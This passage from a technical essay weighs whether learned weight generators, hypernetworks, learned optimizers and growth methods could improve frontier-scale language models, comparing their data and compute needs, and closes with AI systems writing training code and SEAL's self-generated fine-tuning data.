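If a learned optimizer did work at this scale, even a small saving would be worthwhile, since one percent of Grok 4's computation is 5·10²⁴ operations, more than LongCat-Flash's whole run. But it would have to save computation beyond what Muon already saves. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites work by Essential AI (2025) in which Muon improves the trade-off between computation and training time, so the objection that Muon's updates are slow may matter less in large runs.

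### How many trained networks a method needs

| Method | What it learned from | Could a developer collect the same at frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of whole language models | 100 trained models per size | Only with the computation of about 16 full training runs |
| LoRAcle | Up to 100,000 adapters for one model | Probably, since each adapter takes little training |
| Hypernetwork for adapters | One frozen model and many texts | Yes |
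| Graph hypernetwork | Many small architectures and a dataset, no trained weights | Not needed |
| Learned optimizer | Many short runs on tiny tasks | Not needed |
| Growth operator | One smaller trained model | Yes |

Wang, Wang and Wang count over a million public checkpoints on Hugging Face and more than 22,000 LoRA adapters for the Llama family, but very few of the checkpoints have close to a trillion weights. Because those few differ in architecture, tokenizer and optimizer as well as training data, a generator cannot learn from them how weights depend on the training data.

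Biggs and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own collection of models. Repeating that for 100 models at Grok 4's scale, even with a shared trunk, would take about 8·10²⁷ operations, sixteen times as many as training Grok 4 took. At the sizes tried so far, the models such a generator produces are slightly worse than a model trained normally.

A hundred models might also not be enough at that size. Biggs and colleagues compared the weights of models trained on single kinds of text, with four models per kind. The kind of text explained 94% of the variation in weights at 51 million weights, 92% at 124 million and 87% at 355 million. The rest came from differences between runs on the same text, which a generator cannot predict from the requested mixture. That unpredictable share grew with model size, though the trend rests on only three sizes.

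A developer also has many checkpoints from its own large run, but they are a poor substitute for separately trained networks because they all come from one trajectory. p-diff trained its generator on checkpoints from a single run, and averaging those checkpoints did as well as the generator.

### Quality at the largest sizes

None of these methods has clearly beaten the best ordinary training at the largest size where anyone compared the two, once the computation for building the method is included. Huang and colleagues' learned optimizer did worse than Muon on a network with 1.3 billion weights, and growing a network by shrink-zero-perturb lost its advantage in tests that included the computation for training the small model.

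The 774-million-weight result for graph hypernetworks has a weak baseline. The weakness is plainer in the GPT-2 models that Zhou and colleagues also trained on WikiText-2, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia text. From random weights, GPT-2-Small reached a perplexity of about 250 and GPT-2-Medium about 350. Starting from predicted weights lowered GPT-2-Medium's perplexity to 219, a large improvement over a model that had barely learned the language.

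Weight generators have come closest to matching ordinary training on images. RPG, which Kai Wang and colleagues published in 2025, generates image classifiers of up to 200 million weights. Its version of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, takes under 90 seconds to generate and comes within a few tenths of a percent of the trained network's ImageNet accuracy. A system that learns to imitate trained networks could not be expected to do much better. Wang, Wang and Wang acknowledge that most results in the field match well-tuned training but do not consistently beat it.

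### The case for optimism

*Position* is the fullest recent argument that weight generation will become a standard tool. Its authors have a stake in the answer. Peihao Wang led the work on LiGO, and Kai Wang led p-diff and RPG and works in the Tencent group behind HY-WU. They are nonetheless fairly careful about what works, and sort the field by how feasible each kind of generation is:

- Adapters and other small updates to a frozen model are the most mature. HyperDreamBooth, for example, adapts an image generator to one person's face in about 20 seconds, 25 times faster than the method it replaces.
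- Complete image networks of 10 to 200 million weights are "increasingly competitive" with trained ones.
- Weights for architectures that the generator has not seen remain an open problem.

They treat complete models at frontier scale as open too.

One of their arguments is about the shape of weight space. Separately trained networks are often connected by paths along which the loss stays low. Around a trained network, the loss rises steeply in only a few directions and barely changes in the rest, and some networks train successfully when their weights can move only within a small subspace. If good weights occupy such a thin and regular region, a generator has far less to learn than the number of weights suggests.

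I would expect this to hold for large models as well, but it doesn't help much on its own.

Finding the region still requires a collection of trained models, which nobody has at frontier scale. *Position* also notes that low-loss paths between networks don't provide a method for picking a good point, and that researchers dispute whether training stays in one small subspace.

The other argument is that weight generation can matter without replacing the training of whole foundation models, because it can replace the many small optimizations that developers run repeatedly, such as adapting a model to a task, a user or a document. That is a reasonable standard for a useful tool, but it sets aside the question of frontier-scale improvement. Generating adapters saves fine-tuning runs but doesn't improve the base model.

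The paper's evidence also needs checking against its sources. It credits Knyazev and colleagues' GHN-2 with predicting all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50, "achieving 50% ImageNet top-5 accuracy", but the accuracy for ResNet-50 in the original experiments was 5.3%.

### Obstacles that more computation might remove

Learned optimizers have the best prospects, because a rule that works on one weight at a time applies to a target of any size. Several things could still go wrong on the way up:

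- Moudgil and colleagues ran their language models in 32-bit precision, to keep rounding problems separate from problems with the optimizer. They tried a 16-bit format only on an image classifier, where it caused no instability. Large models normally train in 16 bits or fewer.
- The language models in these tests were ordinary transformers. In a mixture of experts, each expert receives gradients only from the tokens that the router sends to it, so its running averages are noisier.
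- The best learning rate changes with size, and nobody can afford to try seven of them on a frontier run. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their method with μP, a set of formulas for carrying settings from small networks to large ones.

All of these can be tested, and the next experiment needs relatively little compute. Training a model of 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight takes about 2·10²² operations, or 0.004% of Grok 4's total. On a GPU that sustains 4·10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 14,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what CLIK took to train. Tuned runs with Muon and AdamW would multiply that several times. Huang and colleagues say that limited compute also kept them from meta-training on larger tasks, which they consider crucial for broader generalization.

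Hypernetworks for adapters could probably grow too. HY-WU's hypernetwork is about a tenth of the size of the model it generates adapters for. At the same proportion, one for Mistral Large 4 would have about 100 billion weights, which is large but feasible for a company that can train the model itself. Its benefit is less clear, since current adapters usually do worse than putting the document in the prompt.

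More computation helps generators of complete models much less, because they lack training examples, and each example is a frontier training run. The way around this shortage would be to learn from small models and generate large ones. *Position* cites a 2025 study by Kaushik and colleagues suggesting that networks of different architectures share low-dimensional subspaces, but calls the finding preliminary. Direct tests have been discouraging so far. Soro and colleagues' generator lost half its accuracy on a ResNet only one block per stage deeper than those it had learned from.

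### Changing weights by writing code and data

Developers improve frontier models by training them more or by training the next model differently. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of training before releasing its weights, and Stanciuc reports that this raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. AI systems increasingly help with this work, but they do so by writing the code and data used in training.

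Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a later post on the pace of AI development, it estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Writing code was only part of what limited that rate. Experiments still need computation, and people still choose among the results.

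This route avoids most of the gaps in size and data. A training program is about as long for a trillion weights as for a billion, and a language model can read all of it. An AI system can try a change on a small model first, as people do. It needs no collection of trained networks because it has already learned from a great deal of code and research. The gap in computation remains because someone still has to run the training.

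*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, which comes closer to a model that changes its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes its own training text, such as a list of the passage's implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on that text produces an adapter, and the adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The accuracy of those answers is the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write more useful training text.

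With a 7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on the passage itself gave 33.5% accuracy, barely above the 32.7% without it. Fine-tuning on text that SEAL generated gave 47.0%, about the same as text from the much stronger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). The model produces only the training examples, and gradient descent computes the weight changes, so each passage needs a short training run, whereas Doc-to-LoRA or CLIK would take under a second. As with other repeated fine-tuning, accuracy on earlier passages falls as the model learns more of them.
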